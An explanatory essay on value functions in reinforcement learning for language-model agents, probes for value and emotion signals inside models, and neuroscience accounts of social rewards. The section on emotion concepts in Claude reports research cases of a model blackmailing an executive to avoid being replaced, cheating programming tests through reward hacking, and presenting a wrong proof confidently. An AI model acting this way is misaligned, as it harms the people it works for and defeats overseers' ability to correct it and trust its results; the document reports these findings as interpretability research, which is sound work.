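With dense rewards, which score progress along the way, the token-by-token critic did much worse than GRPO, and the turn-by-turn critic did much better than both. GiGPO, which has no critic but compares different actions taken from the same situation, beat GRPO by 35 points when rewards were sparse but lost to it when they were dense. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as whether it includes a critic. These differences are also less certain than they look, because Chen and colleagues repeated the Sokoban evaluations of each trained model but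 don't report repeating the training.

Turn-level estimates may work well because a search agent's prospects seem to change mostly when results come back, and much less while it writes a query. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined a critic's estimates over 16,323 turns by such an agent and found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within an attempt. However, Hou and colleagues found that a turn-level critic did worse than a token-level one in their experiments, so the best step size may depend on the task.

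The critic can be small. Hou and colleagues note that a full-sized one roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of their critic's 28 processing layers and got higher success rates than with all 28 on a test of household tasks and a test of online shopping. The smaller critic also cut the time spent on value estimates by about 90%. These results fit Sutskever's suggestion that emotions might be useful because they are simple. But Chen and colleagues trained each critic for its own set of tasks, so the results don't show that a simple critic works across a broad range of situations.

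### How many attempts a critic saves

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size, the number of attempts that go into each update of the policy. Wei and colleagues varied it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for maths and one with 4 billion for work in a computer terminal. The scores below are averages over several tests. The last column shows whichever version of PPO did best, a choice that slightly favours the critic.

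| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | Best PPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3% | 45.2% |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5% | 47.3% |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3% | 48.1% |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Terminal work | 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Terminal work | 512 | 32.9% | 38.8% |
| Terminal work | 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% |

The critic helped when there were few attempts but gave no advantage when there were many. In maths, the version that relied most on the critic fell behind, scoring 46.9% at the largest batch size.

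Bias and variance explain this pattern. Wei and colleagues measured how closely an update points in the direction that would improve the policy fastest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the expected closeness is about

c ÷ √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the number of attempts, ν (nu) is the amount of noise, and c is how closely the update would match with unlimited attempts. Bias lowers c. Suppose a critic brings ν down from 1,000 to 100 but also lowers c from 1 to 0.8. With 100 attempts, the closeness is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without. The two methods are level at 1,500 attempts. These numbers are invented, but when Wei and colleagues measured real updates in simulated control tasks, the formula predicted the results well.

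In longer tasks, the critic keeps its advantage up to a larger number of attempts per update. In one control task, a program learned to swing up a pole and balance it. When the task lasted 5 steps, GRPO was already ahead of PPO that relied heavily on its critic with 4 attempts per update. It needed 256 attempts at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200. As the task grew 40 times longer, the noise in GRPO's updates grew about 41 times. In a harder task with a simulated running animal, the noise grew 28 times, and at 200 steps the versions of PPO that relied lightly on the critic were still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. The survey's estimate that the signal is 100 times weaker over 100 turns fits this roughly proportional growth if noise is measured as variance.

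A critic also uses computing time. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of processor time instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours that Wei and colleagues spent training the critic in advance, but PPO would still have used less time with those included. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO and used 18–29% less computing. The terminal results come from one training run for each setting, so it is uncertain exactly when the critic stops saving computing time.

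People are at the far end of this scale. E.V.R., like anyone else, could not enter the same partnership 16 times and compare the results. Someone who learns from a single attempt has no group average to use as a baseline, so they must rely on an estimate learned from other situations. Wei's results make it plausible that evolution would favour something like a critic in animals that can't safely repeat their mistakes, but they don't show that the critic is a feeling.

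The critics in these experiments also had information that no feeling has. Wei and colleagues gave the maths critic the reference answer and the terminal critic the hidden tests that would grade the work. This does no harm to the finished model, which works without the critic. But a critic given the answer or the tests has a much easier job than a student who senses that a proof is going wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a critic could judge a task whose answer nobody knows yet.

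### Long tasks and undisclosed methods

Some developers now disclose that they use critics. Hou and colleagues report that Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that a coding agent's developers chose PPO partly because their software splits long sessions into pieces with different beginnings, which leaves GRPO no natural group to compare. A critic can also use test results hidden from the agent, and training can penalize a single bad action, such as a wrong tool call, without penalizing the whole session.

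*T1* (2026), on another terminal agent, describes a trial of GRPO before its developers chose PPO with a full-sized critic. The agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps. This very short trial doesn't show that GRPO fails at this kind of work. Wei and colleagues trained their terminal agents for 200 steps, and GRPO improved a great deal when it had enough attempts.

Meanwhile, the leading laboratories have built systems that handle much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as Sutskever's interview. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview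 in March 2026 and reported a figure of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase since the interview is still large.

These results don't settle whether long tasks require a value function, because the laboratories don't say whether they train with critics. If they train without them, then better pre-training, more attempts or better training tasks were enough. If they use critics, Sutskever's forecast had already come true, which he allowed for when he said that developers would use value functions "if not already". METR also measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by the number of steps. A 16-hour task may give an agent plenty of feedback along the way, such as error messages and failed tests, which makes credit assignment easier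 than the length suggests.

### Faster learning and better generalisation

A value function addresses credit assignment more directly than the other difficulties of long tasks. A good critic can find the faulty step within a single attempt, but a bad one can be worse than none, as the failures of token-level critics show.

Sutskever told Patel that reinforcement learning has low sample efficiency, meaning it uses a lot of computing to produce long attempts but learns relatively little from each. He said good value functions might make it more productive. The experiments support this at small batch sizes. They also mostly support his remark that a learner could do the same things without a value function, "just more slowly", since GRPO caught up in both maths and terminal work. But in the hardest control task, GRPO had still not caught up even with 65,536 attempts per update. If each attempt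 takes a week or costs thousands of dollars, a learner without a value function might never learn the task.

Sutskever was more concerned about generalisation. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after only 100. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. He thought current models resemble the first. A learned value function might help the first student reach the same level in 2,000 hours instead of 10,000, but it wouldn't necessarily make her better at work outside competitions.

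None of the experiments shows that a critic solves the problem of generalisation. Wei and colleagues trained their maths model on one collection of problems and tested it on five others, and at large batch sizes the versions with and without a critic did equally well. This was a mild test, since all the problems were maths. The critic also has to generalise. If it has learned only from coding tasks, its estimates for a negotiation or an experiment may be worthless, and a policy trained on them will learn the wrong things. And if developers discard the critic after training, it can't guide the model in a new situation as a person's unease might.

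### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has kept its work almost entirely secret, so it is not publicly known whether it is testing his ideas. Nvidia announced an investment in the company in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever said the research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". That could include emotions and value functions, though he didn't name either. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, published in August, notes that the architecture, training method and timing are officially unknown.

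Rumours of a launch spread the same month. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article also noted that the company had published no research in its two years. On 26 August the Israeli newspaper Globes, again citing Baker, reported that a launch was due by early the following week. Citing unnamed experts, it described a model that keeps learning by updating itself as it reads. Sutskever did not comment. Even if the description is right, a model could keep learning after its training with or without a value function.

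The company did not confirm any of this at the time. On 22 October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* put the company's total funding at $8 billion and quoted its aim of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but mentioned no released model or published method.

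## Value-like and emotion-like signals inside language models

A language model might not need a separate critic if its own network already estimated how well an attempt was going. Patel raised this possibility by asking whether pre-training might implicitly supply what the brain-damaged man had lost. Sutskever answered that it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious". Researchers have looked inside trained models for signals that might provide such an estimate. Some predict whether an attempt will succeed, and others represent emotions such as fear and desperation.

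### Probes and steering

As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To build a *probe*, researchers collect many hidden states and label each with the quantity they want to read, such as whether the model's attempt at a problem ended in a correct answer. They then train a small program to predict the label from the hidden state, without changing the language model, and test the program on new problems.

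A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something trivial, such as the length of a solution. Long solutions fail more often than short ones, so a probe that detects only length could still predict failure fairly well.

*Steering* tests whether a pattern affects behaviour. Researchers find a direction, which is a list of numbers typical of some concept, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs. If the hidden state were just (3, 1) and the direction for fear were (0.6, 0.8), steering with a strength of 2 would give (4.2, 2.6). Subtracting the direction weakens the concept. If either change alters the model's behaviour, something in that direction influences what the model does.

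### Predicting whether an attempt will succeed

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a probe to read the hidden states of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, as it worked on maths problems. The probe could predict whether the model's next intermediate answer would be correct before the model reached it. About 60% of the way to an answer, the probe's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.03 on average. The probe got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones as the model approached each answer, as we would expect of a value estimate.

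Researchers have since tested how much of this success comes from obvious clues. They often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random successful attempt above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. Their probe scored 0.81 on both. A program using only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe's lead was probably not due to chance, but it was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum meaningful difference.

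A question's difficulty also helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the *same* question. The second result matters more for the comparison with value functions, because knowing that a problem is hard doesn't help a learner choose between two approaches to it.

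Larger models may contain better estimates, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports its probe's Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and result, as 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Lower is better, but the score also depends on how often a model succeeds. If a model is right 85% of the time, a constant guess of 0.85 scores about 0.13 without using any information from inside the model.

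### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few numbers in the hidden state carry the value estimate. They trained a probe with the prediction-error method from Sutton and Barto's textbook, then removed its inputs until fewer than 1% remained, and its predictions hardly got worse. Xu and colleagues called the remaining numbers "value neurons", after the neurons that carry value signals in animals.

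Before the models had written any of their answers, these neurons gave an average AUROC of 0.67 across four small models and two sets of problems. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52, and question length alone gave 0.62. For the smallest model, question length had a higher AUROC than the value neurons on both sets. The estimate was weak at the start but much better once the model had a response to evaluate, with the probe's AUROC mostly above 0.8 by the end.

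Xu and colleagues also looked for prediction errors. As in VinePPO, they estimated the chance of success before and after each paragraph of a solution by counting successful continuations. They took the change as the paragraph's prediction error. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state, and again a small set of numbers was enough. In the examples, one of these "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

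Real dopamine neurons also fire at their normal rate when everything goes as expected. Xu and colleagues trained and tested their probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so their main result doesn't show whether the artificial dopamine neurons do the same.

### Finding the fatal step

Sutskever wanted a value function to identify the choice that ruined an attempt. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could do this. They had the model continue from many points in each failed attempt and looked for the step after which its chance of success never again rose above 10%. Some attempts had no such step, because the model could still have succeeded from every point they checked.

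In the smaller model, the researchers trained a probe specifically to find the fatal step. In ten runs it never beat a simple rule that guessed a late step using only the length of the attempt. An average of five such probes beat the rule, but only in one of two set-ups. In the larger model, a probe trained on the success rates of continuations did worse than the rule every time.

The probe that scored 0.81 overall was also too optimistic about ruined attempts. In the larger model, it gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of the failures that the model could still have rescued. A second probe, trained differently, used the same hidden states and ranked the ruined attempts below the rescuable ones. A probe's estimate of how well an attempt is going therefore depends partly on how researchers train the probe.

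This test is somewhat harder than a value function should have to pass, because whether a step counts as fatal depends on the model's chances at later points in the same attempt, and the probe's input includes only the earlier text. In the larger model, the main probe's estimate fell at the fatal step, even compared with other steps at a similar point, but the fall was too unreliable to locate the mistake.

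### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues came close to performing a frontal lesion on a language model. They set the most important 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These are the results for the second layer:

| Test | Type of task | Intact model | Value neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition maths | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 93.0% | 52.8% |
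| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recall of facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

In the fifth layer, the same operation cut the MATH500 score to 1.2%. Removing a random 1% of neurons made almost no difference.

E.V.R.'s reasoning scores stayed high, so his problem was nearly the opposite. A defender of the comparison could reply that solving a maths problem involves many small choices about what to try next, so a model without value estimates would fail at reasoning.

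But ordinary damage could produce the same pattern. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. The chance of getting all 20 right falls from 82% to 36%, while accuracy on a one-step factual question falls only from 99% to 95%. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that the value neurons may overlap with unusually large numbers in the model, which might be necessary for other reasons.

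The tests that revealed the patients' difficulties would make a better comparison. Researchers could check whether a model without its value neurons, like Elliot, can list workable options but not choose one, and whether its preferences become circular, like those of Camille's patients.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines a different kind of signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and identified the pattern of activity typical of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

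The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the message changed. The vectors also affect preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. It tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose that option. Damasio thinks somatic markers influence human choices in a similar way, but they involve the body, which the model lacks.

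In one test of misconduct, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of these scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

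Another experiment gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete without cheating. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. Strengthening "desperate" increased this cheating, known as reward hacking, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" increased cheating as much as strengthening "desperate" did. The model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated when the researchers weakened "calm", but its reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical when they strengthened "desperate".

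### Prospects or a character's emotion

In the programming tests, the "desperate" signal looks like a value estimate with the sign reversed, since it rises as the chance of passing falls. It also rises when the model is about to run out of tokens in a long coding session. Its drop after a successful cheat is consistent with this reading. If passing the tests is the reward, a cheat that passes them improves the model's prospects, even though it leaves the user's problem unsolved.

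Other observations don't fit a value function, which has to keep estimating the learner's own prospects, whoever else appears in the text. The same "desperate" vector became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret, although those emails were about the executive's prospects. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand. If Claude is writing a story, they represent the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own role when the story ends. To test whether the "desperate" vector tracks the model's own prospects, researchers could measure it at many points in an attempt and compare it with how often continuations from those points succeed.

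The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the emotion vectors represent emotions. She suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe situations in emotional language, so an emotion vector would capture part of the model's representation of the situation. On this view, activation of the "desperate" vector falls when the model finds a way to cheat because it now has a way forward, rather than because a feeling has passed.

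Peiris draws much of her evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In one episode, the model tried to prove something that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active during the real attempts, then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. That argument is weak, because people are often pleased with wrong answers. The episode is more of a problem for the view that the vectors represent value estimates, because the estimate was either badly wrong or tracking how finished the work looked.

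Peiris's account of the situations may support interpreting the vector as a value signal elsewhere, since "no way forward" and "a way forward" roughly describe low and high prospects. If she is right about the programming tests, the vector is less like an emotion than its name suggests, but it could still be related to a value estimate.

### Nervous and desperate

Vectors for equally unpleasant emotions seem to push behaviour in different directions, as fear and anger do in people. Strengthening "desperate" increased blackmail, but so did *weakening* "nervous". A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, whereas a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Peiris reports that in Mythos Preview, pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and unpleasant ones made them less likely. A single scale from bad to good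 can't account for these effects. They fit the modulator reading better, with "nervous" restraining the model and "desperate" making extreme measures more likely.

Reducing "nervous" activity made the model rash rather than indecisive. This resembles E.V.R.'s investment more than his day-long shaves. But weakening one vector leaves the other 170 in place, so it is a much narrower change than the patients' injuries.

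The link between preference and pleasantness may not hold for every model either. In the later tests that Peiris cites, models' preference for a task correlated with emotional intensity (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Perhaps the vectors reflect how engaging a task is more than how good it is.

None of these findings shows that a model feels anything. Anthropic makes this point about the emotion vectors, and it also applies to value neurons, since a number can predict success or change a choice without the model feeling anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

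### Whether pre-training is enough

Anthropic's findings partly answer Patel's question. A model that predicts human writing has to predict what angry, guilty or frightened people do next, and representing emotions should help it do so. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come largely from pre-training. Later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active.

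Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect value estimates as well. In an idealised learner whose choices are partly random,

log π(a) = (Q(a) − V) ÷ τ,

where π(a) is the probability of taking step a, Q(a) is the value of taking it, V is the value of the current situation and τ (tau) sets the amount of randomness. A policy that chooses well therefore contains information about value. However, it contains only differences. Suppose τ is 0.35 and there are two possible steps. If they are worth 0.9 and 0.2, the learner takes the better one 88% of the time. If they are worth 0.75 and 0.05, it does exactly the same, although its prospects are worse. Good choices alone don't require a model to represent how well things are going overall.

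The experimental evidence on this point is indirect, because Xu and colleagues' main models had already gone through reinforcement learning. They compared two models that different developers had trained from the same pre-trained Qwen model, and found value neurons in the same places more often than chance would predict. This suggests pre-training at least partly fixed their positions. The evidence would be weaker if the overlap only reflected numbers that are large in both models.

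### Acting on a signal without learning from it

Unlike a critic, the signals inside a finished model don't improve its policy on their own. When the "desperate" signal rises after a failed test, it can affect what the model tries next in that session, but the weights stay the same, so the model starts the same task in a new session with the same tendencies.

Xu and colleagues used the dopamine neurons to guide choices instead. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the probe picked the one with the highest predicted error, meaning the most unexpected progress. Across three models, this method solved an average of 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for using the models' own estimates of whether a continuation was right. The signal was therefore useful for guiding choices, which the frontal patients' value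 estimates seem to do badly. But an outside program made the choices, so it is unclear how much the model uses the signal by itself.

Developers can also turn internal signals into training signals. Xu and colleagues cite two methods, RLIF and LaSeR, that train models partly or wholly on scores taken from the models themselves. Even without such a method, an emotion vector could affect learning indirectly by changing which behaviour earns reward. If the "desperate" vector makes a model more likely to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the cheating passes the tests that determine the reward, training will make cheating more likely in future.

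## How inborn signals could shape learned values

A developer who trains a language model decides what earns a reward, such as passing a set of tests. A person's brain also needs some initial reward signals, because a value function can only predict what the brain already treats as rewarding. Evolution must have supplied these signals through the genome. It is fairly easy to see how it did so for sweetness or pain. But people also care what others think of them, and Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good explanation for how evolution encoded that concern.

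### A desire with no sensor

Sutskever could imagine the genome containing a recipe for connecting the smell sensor to the dopamine neurons, so that an animal pursues a chemical it smells. But no organ detects social standing. To realise that a colleague has lost respect for her, a woman has to combine a tone of voice, a missed invitation and what she knows about her office. To make her care about her standing, the genome would have to attach a reward to the result of a computation that her brain can't perform until she has learned a lot.

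Sutskever thought that evolution had produced these desires recently and quickly. He also thought they were very reliable, since even people with unusual mental conditions and emotional problems tend to have them. He cited no evidence for either claim.

Patel had just described how the brain could produce such desires. In his account, the brainstem holds an ancient directive to mate with someone successful, the cortex works out what success means in the modern world, and the brainstem gets the cortex to pursue it. He left out how the brainstem would identify the activity in the cortex that represents success.

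Sutskever guessed that the genome might mark a location in the cortex and attach a reward to activity there. This could work because each cortical region is in roughly the same place in everyone. Neurons in the cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, so the neurons that process speech, for example, have to sit together in one region.

He thought this guess was probably false. Patel pointed out that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual area, and he doubted that they stop wanting to be liked. Sutskever gave what he considered a stronger counterexample. Some people lose half their brain to surgery in childhood, and he said, without naming a study, that all the usual regions then develop in the remaining half. If regions can move that far, the genome can't rely on their location.

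A thought's location would be too crude a guide for assigning reward, even in an undamaged brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, who assigns valence to thoughts, writes that hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does. Both thoughts involve the same kinds of information, so a reward attached to a whole brain region could not differ between them.

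### Creatures that inherit an evaluation

An early computer simulation shows how evolution could give creatures goals without specifying their behaviour. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in.

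Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The *action network* turned what the creature sensed into a move, and it changed during the creature's life. The *evaluation network* turned the same information into a number for how good the situation was, and it stayed fixed. If the number rose after a move, learning made that move more likely in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely.

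Suppose the evaluation network rates an empty field at 0.3 and a field with a plant nearby at 0.5. A creature that moves towards a plant gets a signal of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and learns to approach plants. A creature whose network rated predators highly would learn to approach them and probably die before reproducing. Over generations, selection should therefore favour evaluation networks that lead creatures to learn useful behaviour.

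Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive more successfully than either alone. But they reported no statistical tests and left out many of the simulation's settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times. A run stopped when every creature had died, or after 2,000 steps.

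| Version | Average survival of the population | Populations alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 steps | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but by a small margin. Creatures that learned without inheritance survived 109 steps longer than those with fixed networks, and inheritance added only another 61. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement. The limit of 2,000 steps restricted how far the evaluation networks could evolve. The simulation shows that selection can produce useful inborn goals, but not that they bring a large benefit.

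It also leaves out the hard part of Sutskever's puzzle. In the rebuilt version, each creature received 28 numbers, most of which described how close the nearest plant, predator or other object was in each direction. Evolution could attach a rating directly to "predator nearby", but no number represented reputation.

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) comes closer to social desires. Its simulation evolved networks that computed rewards from social features. Five players shared each reward network, which was selected for the group's total score, while the players' policies were selected for their individual scores. Selection could therefore favour a reward that made players help the group. However, the researchers chose the social features the networks received, whereas a child has to learn to recognise respect or contempt.

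### The learning part and the steering part

To explain this missing step, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with largely random connections. The genome wires the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, to produce inborn reactions and rewards, which make pain bad and make eating good when a person is hungry.

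Everything a person knows is in the learning part, as unlabeled patterns of activity. The steering part can't determine from a pattern in the cortex itself that it stands for a spider, let alone a disappointed friend. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

In his account, the steering part has its own crude senses. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, might respond to something that skitters like a spider. It would sometimes respond to a centipede by mistake and miss a spider sitting still. Its response sets off an inborn reaction that makes the person tense and alert.

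Other groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn to predict this reaction. Each predictor receives activity from the cortex, compares its output with what the steering part does, and changes its connections to reduce the error. Because the cortex's pattern for "spider" is usually active when the reaction occurs, the predictor learns to respond to that pattern. Its output can then trigger the reaction by itself. A person who hears there is a spider behind them will tense up, even though the brainstem has detected nothing.

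The concept would not need a fixed location in the cortex, because the predictor learns from whichever patterns there come before the reaction. If a child lost half the brain and a region developed on the other side, a surviving predictor could still learn from that region. The genome would have to specify the reaction and the predictor, but not the concept.

A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that people should then become afraid of everything near the spider. Byrnes replied that the alarm pulls attention to the spider, which pushes most other thoughts out of mind before the predictor learns. He accepted that some fear spreads, but thought it was usually too weak to notice.

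Suppose, for example, that the predictor gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of all the concepts in mind. The step size is 0.1, and the full spider reaction counts as 1. When a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dim basement, the concepts for the bike, the basement and the dim light each gain a weight of 0.1. Another bike in a bright gym then produces a reaction of 0.1, while the original bike in the dim basement produces 0.3. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five unrelated places, the weight for "exercise bike" would reach 0.41 (1 − 0.9⁵), and seeing bikes without spiders would lower it again.

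### How sympathy could work

Another person's feelings are harder to detect than a spider. Byrnes doubts that the brain detects them mainly through inborn responses to facial expressions, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He proposes that it instead reuses predictors trained on one's own feelings. For example, when a man sees his friend Zoe shut her finger in a door, his brain might use a predictor trained on his own pain.

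1. The man has been in pain many times. When he paid attention to it, the concept of pain in his cortex was active at the same time as the pain signal in his steering part. A predictor learned to link the two. He also learned that people in pain wince.
2. When he looks at Zoe, inborn detectors for human faces, voices and movement switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.
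3. The flag briefly turns his attention away from the sensations of his own body. His concept of pain no longer has to match what he feels, so the sight of Zoe wincing can activate it.
4. The predictor responds to the concept as it did when the pain was his own. Learning stops for that moment. Otherwise the predictor would treat Zoe's pain as a false alarm, and his sympathy would fade each time he saw someone suffer.
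5. The steering part now receives the predicted pain while the flag is on, a combination that indicates someone else's pain. If it classes Zoe as a friend, her pain becomes unpleasant for him. If it classes her as an enemy, her pain becomes pleasant.

The strength of the reaction also depends on how much seems to be at stake with this person. A simplified formula is

social reward = friendliness × stakes × how the other person seems to feel.

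If Zoe is a friend with a friendliness of 0.8, the stakes are 0.5 and her pain is −1, the man receives −0.4. If she is also his boss and the stakes are 1, he receives −0.8. If she is an enemy with a friendliness of −0.8 and the stakes are 0.5, he receives +0.4, which is the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer. Byrnes gives diagrams rather than numbers, and thinks the real relation is more complicated than multiplication.

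One reader doubted that a person's own happiness and the thought "she's happy" have enough in common for a predictor to respond to them similarly. Byrnes compared them to "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", two different thoughts that share the concept of juggling. The comparison makes some overlap plausible, but it doesn't show that the overlap is strong enough to make someone feel pain at another person's pain.

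### From sympathy to good standing

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. The circuit is most active when Zoe makes eye contact with the man, turns to face him or speaks to him, because these events set off his inborn detectors. Zoe is usually thinking about him at those moments, so if she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with him. He therefore comes to find her good opinion rewarding. His brain can learn this without a detector for reputation, because its ordinary detectors for people respond at the moments when someone's feelings are likely to be about him.

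In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel discussed Sutskever's question with Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. Marblestone thought Byrnes essentially had an answer, though he called the work "very speculative".

To illustrate embarrassment, Marblestone imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening to the podcast and complaining that Marblestone had explained his ideas badly. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for LeCun or podcasts, but if Marblestone's predictors have learned which thoughts come before inborn shame, the thought of an annoyed expert can trigger that shame. He then learns to take more care next time, even though he only imagined the complaint.

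The proposal could also explain how evolution produced social desires quickly. Marblestone argued that the genome only has to specify a few important signals, some crude ways of detecting them and a general way of learning. Patel compared an inborn reward to a line of computer code, and noted that even a thousand such lines would take up little of the genome's roughly three gigabytes.

### The evidence so far

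Marblestone's main physical evidence comes from atlases of cell types, especially in the mouse, which show far more types in the regions Byrnes assigns to the steering part than in the cortex. Marblestone thinks special cell types let the genome specify which neurons connect, whereas a learning network can repeat the same few types many times. This fits Byrnes's division, but the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might need many cell types too. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what they do.

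Evidence for the predictors is similarly indirect. Marblestone mentioned that in flies, separate dopamine signals train separate groups of neurons to link what the fly senses with food or harm. This resembles a set of predictors. But food and harm are outcomes that a fly's body can detect, so the comparison doesn't extend to reputation.

The account also depends on inborn detectors for faces and threats. Marblestone told Patel that the superior colliculus has an inborn ability to detect both, but he didn't discuss any experiments. Byrnes is confident that inborn detectors for members of the same species exist, since nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else. He is less sure where the visual detectors are, and criticises the methods of some studies.

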